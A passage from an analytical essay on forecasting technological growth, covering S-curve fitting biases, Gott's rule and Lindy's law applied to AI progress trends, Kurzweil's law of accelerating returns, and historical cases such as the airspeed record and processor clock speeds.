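Modis found the same bias in practice. He estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves to historical data, and he writes that every fitting program is biased toward a low ceiling, more so when the data are noisy. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even with this correction, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

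Modis told critics of the Nobel forecast that he had been unlucky and that 18% was within the error he expected. That is a fair defence of one forecast, but his correction depends on his own judgement of what is reasonable, so another forecaster with the same data could reach a different ceiling.

A fitted curve that bends at the present is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to slow, since the method tends to produce such a curve whether or not a slowdown is coming. Peak oil forecasts and the February 2026 analysis of METR's AI data both relied on fitted curves of this family. A forecaster who predicts a slowdown needs another reason to expect one. Such forecasts may still be right, because a quantity that really has reached its inflection point would produce the same result.

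### Good fits from the wrong curve

In all these simulations, the forecaster knows that the true curve is logistic. With real data, forecasters have to choose among many S-curves, and Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, found that goodness of fit to past measurements does not identify the right one. This makes sense because growth curves look alike at the start. If several curves agree over the period that the data cover, they will all fit well, and small measurement errors will decide which fits best. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis of AI time horizons, found four models that fitted METR's measurements equally well but disagreed strongly about the future.

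Modis gives more weight to a good fit. He would prefer forecasters to have a reason to expect logistic growth, such as a population that can multiply and competes for a limited resource, but he accepts a close match over a large section of the curve as evidence that the growth is logistic. He admits that he has seen later data invalidate forecasts from excellent fits. In *Prediction*, he had argued that forecasters should attribute such failures to how they used the model, not to the theory. A forecaster who follows that advice will never count a failed forecast as evidence against logistic growth.

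Forecasters also have to choose which measure to fit. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue since its founding, and got very different forecasts. He preferred the cumulative version because he thought Microsoft was filling a niche that might be half full, a judgement about the company that could not be confirmed from the revenue figures alone. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) treats the choice of measure as a common source of error and warns against using cumulative totals, annual additions and market shares interchangeably. It adds that overconfident curve fitting is a particular danger with technologies in their formative phase.

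### Information from outside the data

Defenders of early forecasts can reply that forecasters often have information beyond the measurements. For some quantities, they know the ceiling. For example, no more than 100% of households can own a telephone, and a disease cannot infect more people than the total population.

If the curve is logistic and its ceiling is known, early data are enough to date the inflection point. The reader who ran the Bayesian calculation on Cook's example pointed out that the early tail is enough once the ceiling and growth rate are fixed. But a known maximum may be higher than the level at which growth stops, since some households never buy a telephone. The forecaster also has to guess the term that slows growth. Every curve in the following table starts at 0.1% of the same ceiling with the same growth rate.

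| Slowing term | Early doubling times to half the ceiling | Early doubling times to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2 − 2y/L) | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| 1 − (y/L)² | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| 1 − y/L (logistic) | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| 1 − √(y/L) | 12.0 | 17.7 |

If the quantity doubles every two years at first, the dates for reaching half the ceiling lie within six years of each other, while the dates for reaching 90% of it spread over 14 years. Knowing the ceiling therefore removes most of the uncertainty about distant dates, especially for milestones well below it. But the quantities behind singularity forecasts, such as the computing power a dollar buys, have no agreed ceiling.

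The second half of a logistic curve mirrors the first, but a forecaster has to know where the middle is to use this symmetry, and early data do not show that. Modis's claim in *Prediction* that one can intuitively predict the rest of a growth process from half of it therefore helps only once the midpoint is known.

Many S-curves are also asymmetric. *A Method to Select Between Gompertz and Logistic Trend Curves* (Franses, 1994) notes that the two curves can look alike in some phases of growth, although only the logistic is symmetric. Even a forecaster who knew the level at which growth was fastest would get a ceiling 36% higher from a Gompertz curve than from a logistic one. Franses proposed a statistical test for choosing between them, but the true curve may be neither. A curve with the slowing term min(1, 2 − 2y/L) takes 2.3 early doubling times to rise from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, but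 only 1.6 to rise from 50% to 90%. A forecaster at the midpoint who assumed symmetry would therefore overestimate the time left to reach 90%.

A known mechanism can tell us more than early data, provided that it includes whatever will stop the growth. Suppose that an infected person meets others at random. When half the population has caught the disease, half of those meetings are with people who already have it, so each infected person passes it on at half the early rate. This reasoning gives the slowing term in the logistic equation. If each case would infect three others in a population with no immunity, an epidemiologist can calculate, before the curve bends, that new infections will start to decline once about two-thirds of people are immune. But real people meet the same friends repeatedly and change their habits during an epidemic, so the simple mechanism gives only a rough forecast.

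Technologies rarely have a mechanism that well understood, but forecasters can learn from how earlier technologies spread. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) covers 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and reports that their S-curves have very similar shapes. The Bertalanffy–Richards family of curves, whose inflection point can lie at different shares of the ceiling, describes them well. When the researchers tested their method on data left out of the fit, their central forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread and the forecast looked decades ahead.

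That is far better than Cook's simulations suggest, and it is good evidence that early forecasts of S-curves are not always worthless. It is compatible with the identifiability problem because the extra information comes from the other technologies. A forecaster who assumes a new technology will follow the usual shape has far fewer possibilities to choose from than one who relies only on a few early measurements.

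Using the result to date a singularity is harder. All 120 technologies had matured, so the researchers could see when each had reached 5% of its ceiling. A forecaster working while growth is still under way does not know whether today's level is 5% of the ceiling or 50%. The database also records how widely people adopted a technology, while singularity forecasts usually depend on how well machines perform. To apply the same curves to computing power or AI, a forecaster would have to assume that performance levels off the way adoption does.

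## Where on the curve to assume one is when the data do not say

Forecasters who cannot tell from the data how much of a trend is left must still make an assumption. They usually know at least how long the trend has lasted. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), a paper largely about the survival of the human species, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast from that duration alone.

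### Gott's rule

Suppose something has lasted t years so far and will last T years in total. The share of its lifetime that has passed is r = t/T. If the observer has arrived at a random moment in that lifetime, r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The thing will last at least x more years if T is at least t + x, or in other words if r is at most t/(t + x). Because every value of r is equally likely,

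P(at least x more years) = t/(t + x)

When x equals t, the probability is one half, so the median forecast is that the thing will last as long again as it already has. With 95% probability, the time remaining is between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times that age.

Gott's argument depends on the assumption that one observes a thing at a random moment in its life. He calls this the Copernican principle, since Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that they occupy a special place. When Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He reasoned that he had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall fell 20 years later, within that range.

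### Lindy's law and the seven-year trend

Scott Alexander applied the same reasoning to AI in his essay on Astral Codex Ten, calling it Lindy's law. He asks the reader to imagine walking past a geyser with a sign giving the time since it last erupted. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if that time is 100,000 years, but quite likely if it is ten minutes. Similarly, he argues, someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

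Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made the trend seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%. By "ends" he means that the trend changes shape, which includes speeding up, so the chance of a slowdown is below 22%.

Alexander calls the further seven years both an average and a median, but under Gott's rule they are only the median. The average is infinite because very long durations are not rare enough. A seven-year trend has a 9% chance of lasting another 70 years and a 1% chance of lasting another 700. Each tenfold increase in the longest duration counted adds about 16 years to the average, so it grows without limit.

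Other versions of Lindy's law do refer to the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), on how long signs of extraterrestrial technology might last, defines the law as an expected remaining life proportional to present age. Long lifetimes are then rarer than under Gott's rule. If the mean remaining life equals the present age t, the chance of lasting at least x more years is the square of t/(t + x). A seven-year trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, compared with 22% under Gott's rule, and its median remaining life is only 2.9 years. The phrase "about as long again" is loose enough to fit either rule.

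### Caves's criticism

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves attacked the derivation. A visitor who finds the Berlin Wall standing can reasonably suppose that the visit is equally likely to fall at any point in the wall's life, but cannot predict when the wall will come down without knowing its age. For someone who does know the age, the Copernican principle adds nothing. They should start from what they already believed about how long such walls last, rule out lifetimes shorter than the wall's current age, and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged.

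For example, Gott's rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Anyone who knows how long people live will reject both figures.

Caves also showed that, when the age is known, Gott's rule is justified only if the prior probability density of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T². The risk of ending at any moment is then inversely proportional to age, so it is 1 in 7 per year for a trend that has lasted seven years and 1 in 14 for one that has lasted fourteen. No lifetime is typical under this distribution, so Caves accepts the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale, such as a usual lifespan or a fixed term of office.

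In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott defended the rule with tests. Of the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared, 312 had left office by 2003 or were near certain to stay within the limits. The 95% range was right for 295 of them, or 94.6%. The rule has to succeed at about this rate when leaders are chosen without regard to how long they have been in power, because about 95% of them will be in the middle 95% of their time in power. The test doesn't show that the rule works for a particular leader who has just taken office or has already ruled for forty years.

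Caves proposed a sharper test with 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. Six were over ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, and Caves offered him odds of two to one. Gott declined, arguing that the rule applies to a random dog and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. All six had died by the time Caves (2008) returned to the subject.

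Gott's best reply is that he does not claim a phenomenon has no time scale, only that he doesn't know what it is. That is a reasonable defence of the rule as a starting point for someone who is ignorant, which is how Alexander presents it, but a poor one once a forecaster knows something relevant. Caves showed how much a known time scale can matter using the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old. Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of surviving another 123 years. A constant risk of closure based on a 60-year human time scale gave 13%, and a compromise that treated past survival as evidence of staying power gave about 30%. For another 492 years, the figures were 20%, 0.03% and 3%. The choice of method matters most for the distant future, so Alexander's 22% is safer than any claim from the same rule about the chance that AI progress continues for decades.

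### Random in time but not in level

Gott's rule concerns time, not the level of a quantity. A forecaster who applied it to the level anyway would assume that today's level is equally likely to be any share of the ceiling. The median ceiling would then be twice the present level, which is also the ceiling that logistic fits to early data tend to give.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) points out that this does not work for an S-curve, which spends most of its duration near the bottom or the top. A logistic curve rising from 1% to 99% of its ceiling spends 26% of that time below 10%, another 26% above 90%, and only about 4% between 45% and 55%. A randomly timed observer will therefore seldom see a quantity at about half its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues accept that Gott's rule can help to date the inflection point if the start of the process is known,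 but cite Caves's papers as a reason for caution.

A quantity whose percentage growth is as fast as ever is not on the upper part of a logistic curve. Most of the time spent on the rest of the curve is near the bottom, so the quantity is probably still far below its ceiling. That is no reason to expect it to reach a given milestone later.

Gott's rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment. Gott would not use it at a wedding, because the guests are invited to see the marriage begin. Analysts do not arrive at random either, since they are drawn to a trend when it is steep. METR published its time-horizon trend in 2025, when the growth it described was already six years old. On a linear scale, an S-curve is steepest at its inflection point, so analysts using that scale are more likely than a random observer to arrive near that point.

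The size of the correction depends on how the number of people watching a trend changes over its life. Suppose that number grows in proportion to the trend's age. Most observers then see the trend late in its life, and the chance that it lasts at least x more years is again the square of t/(t + x). For the seven-year trend, the chance that it ends within two years rises from 22% to 40%.

### The choice of starting date

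Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary place to start. Another possible start is 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the time horizon measured by METR doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023. If a change of pace starts a new trend, the present one is only about three years old. If one counts from the early successes of deep learning, around 2011, it is 15 years old.

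| Age of the trend | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts 10 more years | Median time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40% | 23% | 3 years |
| 7 years | 22% | 41% | 7 years |
| 15 years | 12% | 60% | 15 years |

The rule gives no way to choose between these rows. A forecaster has to define what counts as the same trend continuing and use that definition for both the start and the end. It would be inconsistent to ignore the change of pace in 2023 when calculating the trend's age and then count a similar change in 2027 as its end.

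### Modelling the causes

The alternative is to work out what produces the growth and what could stop it. Alexander agrees this is better where possible. His example is the airspeed record. An engineer could have calculated the top speed of the last type of engine, and an economist could have seen that no government would pay for a faster one.

Gott also accepts that more information gives narrower forecasts. On 27 May 1993, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days. Gott's rule predicted with 95% confidence that he would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Taking into account the constitutional rules, including the two-term limit, and the chances of death, removal and re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after 27 May 1993.

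A causal model of a growth trend must list the inputs, forecast how fast each will grow, and estimate how much the measured quantity rises when each input does. It must also specify how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. For AI, the main inputs are computing power and the research that produces better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest.

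As a rough estimate from that split, the growth rate would fall to 46% of its present value if computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace. The doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to 285, or to about 180 if the growth of computing power only halved. On these figures, a shortage of computing power would slow the trend without stopping it. The slowdown could be worse, though, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

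Such a model has its own uncertainties. In the same paper, the growth of efficiency on a fixed task ranges from 0.42 to 2.02 a year, nearly a factor of five. A model can also include causes that have not been measured separately. Ge and colleagues treated AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, the newer practice of training models to work through problems step by step. They estimated the inflection point as November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. But they inferred both curves from the time horizons of the same 15 models, so their model adds little information about the future beyond what was already in the trend.

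A causal model should replace the rule of thumb when forecasters can measure the inputs separately from the trend and have independent reason, such as a physical limit or a budget, to think that an input will run short. The model may be reliable for only part of the forecast. Companies plan data centres several years ahead, for example, so a forecaster can use those plans for the near future and the rule of thumb for later years.

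### The burden of proof

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who say AI will never reach some alarming level. If they have a model of the causes, they should show it and explain where existing models go wrong. If they have none, they should explain why they don't use Lindy's law as their default. In his view, the remark that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve meets neither demand, because it does not indicate when the curve will bend.

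The other side replies that extending an exponential also makes a claim about causes. Ge and colleagues argue that extending METR's trend means predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to replace the ones that run out. Breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but more are not guaranteed. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer their own. Some critics go further and consider any growth model incomplete if it omits the exhaustion of its inputs.

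That last demand is too strong. Engineers treat the force of a spring as proportional to its stretch when the stretch is small, and this approximation is useful even to someone who cannot calculate where the spring will break. An exponential forecast is likewise acceptable if the forecaster states how far ahead it is meant to hold.

Alexander's own default also supports long extrapolations less than his essay might suggest. Under Gott's rule, a seven-year trend has a 12.5% chance of changing within a year, so anyone who announces an imminent bend needs strong evidence. But the trend has only a 41% chance of lasting ten more years, so anyone who extends it that far without comment is also predicting the less likely outcome. The further a forecast departs from the default, the greater its burden of proof, and for distant dates much of that burden falls on the people extending the curve.

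### A forecast with three outcomes

A forecaster can combine these possibilities. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away on a seven-year-old trend with a doubling time of 196 days, the same as METR's over 2019–2025. If the trend continues unchanged from October 2026, when the forecast is made, the milestone arrives 5.4 years later, in early 2032.

By Gott's rule, the chance that the trend lasts that long is 7/(7 + 5.4), or 57%. In the other 43% of cases, it ends before the milestone. Suppose, as a guess, that in half of those cases growth slows to 46% of its former rate, as it would if computing power stopped growing. In the other half, growth stops for good and the milestone never arrives.

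If growth slows, the date of the milestone depends on when the slowdown begins. Reaching the milestone takes 11.7 years if the slowdown begins at once and 8.1 years if it begins after three years. Across all the cases, the milestone has a 57% chance of arriving within 5.4 years, 70% within ten years and 78% within twelve, and a 22% chance of never arriving.

The next table repeats the calculation with other ages and a more distant milestone. The median counts "never" as later than every date.

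| Doublings to the milestone | Age of the trend | Arrives on trend | Arrives late | Never | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 36% | 32% | 32% | 9.7 years |
| 10 | 7 years | 57% | 22% | 22% | 5.4 years |
| 10 | 15 years | 74% | 13% | 13% | 5.4 years |
| 20 | 7 years | 39% | 30% | 30% | 18 years |

If the trend has lasted seven years so far, the median date for the milestone ten doublings away is the same as the date from simple extrapolation. For the milestone twenty doublings away, simple extrapolation gives 10.7 years, but the median is 18 years, because the trend would have to last almost eleven more years to reach the milestone by the earlier date, and under Gott's rule it probably won't. Leaving out the 30% of cases in which the milestone never arrives would bring the median back to 10.7 years.

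This gives some support to the argument for later dates, but only for milestones that are many doublings away. The result also depends on the guesses. The probability of never reaching a milestone would be zero if every ending were a slowdown, but if every ending were a stop, it would be 43% for the nearer milestone and 61% for the further one. The calculation leaves out accelerations, which would make some dates earlier. It also treats every stop as permanent, although a new technology can restart growth after an old one reaches its limit.

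## When new technologies take over from old ones

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts depend on new technologies restarting growth when old ones reach their limits. If replacements reliably arrive in time, those limits hardly affect the date of a singularity, but if replacements sometimes come late or not at all, the date can move by decades.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) uses "paradigm" to mean a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking transistors to make computers faster. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. When one nears its limit, researchers look harder for another, and the replacement starts an S-curve of its own. Kurzweil holds that the combined curve stays exponential or grows even faster.

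Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 bought. The machines belong to five generations: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, computers built from separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. In a text on the website Edge, Kurzweil explains that transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could not shrink the tubes any further and still keep the vacuum inside.

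Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time Kurzweil wrote. He explains the acceleration with a feedback loop. Let V be the speed that a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge and that faster computers add knowledge faster:

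V = aW and W′ = bV

Together these give W′ = abW, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, N, which also grows exponentially, so that W′ = abNW. The percentage growth rate is now proportional to N, so it rises exponentially too. He calls this double exponential growth. Unlike hyperbolic growth, it remains finite at every date. The formula he fitted to the data implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and less than eleven months in 2026.

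The model assumes that each new piece of knowledge adds as much speed as the last. Kurzweil considers this conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. But the model leaves out the possibility that useful inventions become harder to find.

### The cost of a late successor

Suppose that each generation of a technology multiplies performance by F before it levels off, and that a new generation arrives every D years. Over many generations, performance grows at an average rate of

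ln(F)/D

If F is 32 and D is 10 years, the rate is 0.35 a year and performance doubles every two years. If successors arrive every 20 years, the rate halves and the doubling time becomes four years. The next table assumes that each generation grows for 10 years and then stays flat until its successor arrives.

| Year | Successor every 10 years | Successor every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
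| 10 | 32 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

The two records are identical for the first ten years. A thousandfold improvement takes about 20 years if each new technology arrives on time and 30 if successors are late, and a millionfold improvement takes about 40 years or 70. Each late successor delays all later milestones by the full length of the gap. Gaps between technologies can therefore postpone a singularity by decades, while a ceiling seldom does so if the milestone lies below it.

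The effect is greater if the intervals keep lengthening. Suppose the first generation lasts 10 years, the next 20, the next 40 and so on. At the end of each generation, after t years in total, performance is (1 + t/10)⁵ times its starting level. In the long run, performance grows more slowly than any exponential, and a millionfold improvement takes 150 years. If the intervals halve each time instead, infinitely many generations fit into 20 years and growth is hyperbolic.

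Kurzweil's claim lies between steady succession and hyperbolic growth. He estimates that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade, so the number of shifts grows exponentially but never reaches infinity. From this he concludes that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate in the year 2000. Halving every decade gives only about 15,000 years. He gets the higher figure by also assuming that the acceleration is itself speeding up.

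### A product of S-curves

In their paper on AI capabilities, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about technologies that multiply one another's effects. They take k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1, and space their inflection points a distance α apart, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the standard logistic curve. The theorem describes three phases:

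- Up to x = 0, before any inflection point, f grows like e^(kx), to within a factor of five.
- Between the first inflection point and the last, f roughly follows e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
- After the last inflection point, at x = kα, f stays between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1.

When components are multiplied together, the percentage growth rate of their product is the sum of their own growth rates. Each component grows at a rate equal to the unused share of its ceiling. At first nearly all of each ceiling is unused, so each of the k components grows at a rate of about 1 and the sum is about k. The sum falls by about 1 each time a component levels off. With three components and α = 4, the growth rate falls as follows:

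| x | Components past their inflection point | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.98 |
| 4 | one, just now | 2.48 |
| 8 | two | 1.50 |
| 12 | all three | 0.52 |
| 16 | all three | 0.02 |

Ge and colleagues write that progress continues exponentially until the last inflection point, with a shrinking base. This is a looser use of "exponential" than usual, since the percentage growth rate falls throughout the middle phase. On a logarithmic axis, the curve bends downwards from the first inflection point.

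The theorem gives the forecaster a fixed list of components, all growing from the start, including those that would peak last, so it does not prove that a succession of technologies must slow down. In the equation that Ge and colleagues fit to AI data, reasoning enters differently, as a factor 1 + cr, where r is the quality of the reasoning and c is a constant. That factor equals 1 until reasoning models exist. If a new technology enters this way every D years and each one multiplies performance by F, performance grows at an average rate of ln(F)/D for as long as new ones keep arriving.

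A technology that nobody has invented yet contributes a factor of 1 to past performance. It therefore has no effect on the data, and no analysis of past growth can show whether it is coming. Ge and colleagues accept this, and say that whether there will be another AI breakthrough as large as reasoning can be judged only from knowledge of the field.

### Three waves of AI systems

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) add S-curves instead of multiplying them. They fitted their model to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and found three waves.

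| Wave | Systems added by the end | Inflection point | Main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 | 1950–1965 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 1967–2020 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 | 2009–2040 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the third wave, deep learning, grew fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A separate logistic curve, fitted to counts of AI papers on a preprint server from 2008 to 2023, has its inflection point in late 2024, and its main period ends in 2036. They infer that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

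The two datasets agree, but both end in 2023, and both fits put the inflection point within two years of that. Logistic curves fitted too early tend to put the inflection point near the end of the data, wherever it really falls. In the fit to AI systems, the third wave had reached only about 42% of its estimated ceiling when the data ended. The end date of 2040, when the fitted curve reaches 97% of its ceiling, adds little information of its own, because Jin and colleagues define a wave's main period symmetrically around its inflection point.

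Jin and colleagues also tried a formula from the study of financial bubbles, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date. On a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, their three-wave model got 168.6 and the bubble formula 168.9. The three-wave model had a much smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%, but the overall score gives little reason to prefer a curve that levels off over one that accelerates.

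Events up to late 2026 can barely test the forecast. On the fitted curve, the arrival rate of new systems peaks at about 96 a year in mid-2024 and falls by only 7% by October 2026, which is less than the expected variation between years. By 2030 the rate should be about a third below the peak, which would be easier to detect.

The breakthrough that would change the forecast may also have happened already. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, after the data ended. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a technology with its own S-curve, whereas Jin and colleagues regard language models as a natural extension of deep learning. If reasoning counts as a new wave, the successor arrived on time.

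Even if the fitted curve is right, the conclusion about the singularity does not follow. In a count of systems, one that barely works has the same weight as one that transforms an industry. The three waves also fit Kurzweil's theory fairly well. Their ceilings add up to 15 systems after the first wave, 79 after the second and 1,743 after the third. The formula ln(F)/D gives a doubling time of 15 years between the first two inflection points, which are 36 years apart, and 7 years between the second and third, which are 31 years apart. Two intervals are too few to establish an acceleration, but nothing in them suggests that the succession is ending. Jin and colleagues themselves expect new breakthroughs before the third wave runs out, as happened with the earlier two.

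### The aircraft speed record

In aviation, the succession of new engine technologies did end. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as the product of three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since.

The fastest propeller aircraft of 1939 flew at 755 km/h. This was close to a physical limit for propeller aircraft, because propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Jet engines have no propeller, and in 1945 a British jet, the Gloster Meteor, reached 976 km/h. By 1965 the American YF-12 had raised the record to 3,332 km/h, a doubling about every eleven years. In 1976 the related SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h, only 6% faster, and no later jet has beaten it. If the 1945–1965 trend had continued, the record would have passed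 150,000 km/h by 2026, several times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

Heat was part of the reason. At three times the speed of sound, air friction makes an aircraft's skin hot enough to weaken aluminium, and the air entering the engine is already very hot before any fuel burns. But these are limits of a particular kind of aircraft. In 1967 the X-15, an American research plane with a rocket engine, flew at 7,274 km/h. Its speed did not count as the official record, because a bomber had carried it into the air. Engineers therefore knew how to fly twice as fast as the SR-71 nine years before it set its record.

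Buyers lacked a reason to pay for faster aircraft. Satellites could take reconnaissance photographs and missiles could deliver weapons without a pilot. Airlines found that most passengers preferred cheap tickets to fast flights, and governments restricted supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

This is a problem for the mechanism in Kurzweil's law. He expects the limits of an old technology to increase the pressure to find a new one, but that pressure comes from buyers who want more of the same quantity. If they stop wanting more, D can become infinite even though a successor is physically possible. A forecaster who expects growth to continue therefore has to show that the next technology can work and that somebody will pay for it.

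### Clock speeds and parallel chips

Demand for cheaper computing did not disappear, so computer hardware is a better case for Kurzweil. But one part of the trend he relied on stopped soon after his essay. He wrote that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years and that smaller circuits also ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled in that time. Because computing power here is the number of transistors multiplied by their speed, the two growth rates add, and each contributes half a doubling a year.

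Clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor completes each second, doubled about every two years between 1993 and 2004. Intel's Pentium ran at 66 million cycles per second in 1993, and the company's fastest desktop chip in 2004 ran at 3.8 billion. Then the rise almost stopped, because engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough as transistors shrank, and faster chips became too hot. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 billion cycles per second in short bursts, compared with the nearly 4,000 billion they would have reached on the old trend.

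Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Graphics chips went further, with thousands of simple units working at once. Parallel processing is a successor technology of a kind, but it does not speed up every task. If 5% of a program has to run one step after another, no number of processors can make the whole program more than 20 times faster. Neural networks suit parallel chips well because they mostly do large multiplications that a chip can split into independent parts. A 2004 forecast that extrapolated the growth in clock speed would therefore have been badly wrong about the speed of a single sequence of steps, but much less wrong about the computing power available for AI.

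The speed of the fastest supercomputers doubled 18 times in the 22.5 years between the 1997 machine in Bostrom's forecast and Fugaku in 2020, or once every 15 months, even though clock speeds stalled during that period. Kurzweil's formula predicts 21 doublings over the same years, and it measures speed per dollar, which doubled fewer than 18 times because Fugaku cost many times more than the 1997 machine. In this comparison of two machines, exponential growth continued through the change of technology, but without the predicted acceleration.

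Kurzweil predicted the wrong successor to Moore's law. He expected the law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Memory manufacturers now stack storage cells in more than 200 layers, but in most processors the transistors that do the calculating still lie in a single layer. The law of accelerating returns correctly implied that some replacement would come, though Kurzweil could not reliably predict which one or how fast it would improve.

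### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reproduces passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's laws only describe past rates of progress and "will work until they don't". More specifically, they argued that a singularity needs better software as well as faster hardware, and that writing such software requires a scientific understanding of human thought.

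Allen and Greaves argued that understanding of the brain would come slowly. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) explains that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation between neurons they find, so the brain becomes harder to understand as they learn more. Allen and Greaves called this effect the complexity brake.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three routes to human-level AI in Allen and Greaves's argument: understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. Copying the brain would also require understanding it, because even a good scan does not show how the parts behave. They expected the "complexity brake", their term for progress becoming harder as understanding deepens, to slow AI research as well.

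The brake's effect depends on how fast research capacity grows. Suppose each generation of technology takes twice as much research as the one before. If the amount of research done each year stays constant, the intervals between generations double and growth is slower than any exponential. If research capacity also doubles with each generation, the intervals stay the same. For a generation every ten years, this requires research to grow by about 7% a year. Kurzweil's feedback loop could supply that growth, since better computers are themselves research tools. The two sides therefore disagree about whether research capacity grows as fast as the difficulty of the problems, which can't be settled just by showing that the problems get harder. AI Impacts makes a related criticism, that one cannot tell from Allen's qualitative claims whether progress will be too slow to meet a given date without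 comparable measures of how fast brain science and AI are advancing.

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*. Allen had remarked that such laws work until they don't. Kurzweil answered that Allen was confusing a single technology with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes did stop shrinking, but research into a replacement increased as that end approached. This is a fair answer for computing, where replacements had arrived several times, but it doesn't show that the next one will arrive, and the same answer would have been wrong for aircraft after 1976.

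Kurzweil also compared his law with thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable, and he thought the same was true of individual inventions and the overall trend. The comparison may explain why progress is smooth within a generation of technology, when thousands of engineers make small improvements. It is much weaker for the changes between generations, because a gas is predictable only when it has an enormous number of molecules, and Kurzweil's record of computing has five generations and four changes between them.

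The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but Kurzweil estimated that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so most of the brain's structure must consist of repeated patterns. This is a good reply to the claim that every neural circuit is unique and must be worked out separately. It is weaker evidence of how long scientists will need to find the patterns, because a short design can be very hard to discover. Kurzweil added that he had never proposed simulating a whole brain without understanding it, so he agreed with Allen that some understanding was necessary.

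AI research has since taken a route that neither side emphasised. Researchers trained large neural networks on text, without first explaining human thought, and the resulting language models can write essays and computer programs. This is strong evidence against the claim that advanced software has to wait for brain science. A complexity brake may still operate within AI research itself. Companies have raised spending on computing power and staff so quickly that rising difficulty could have gone unnoticed.

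## Past technology forecasts that missed, in both directions

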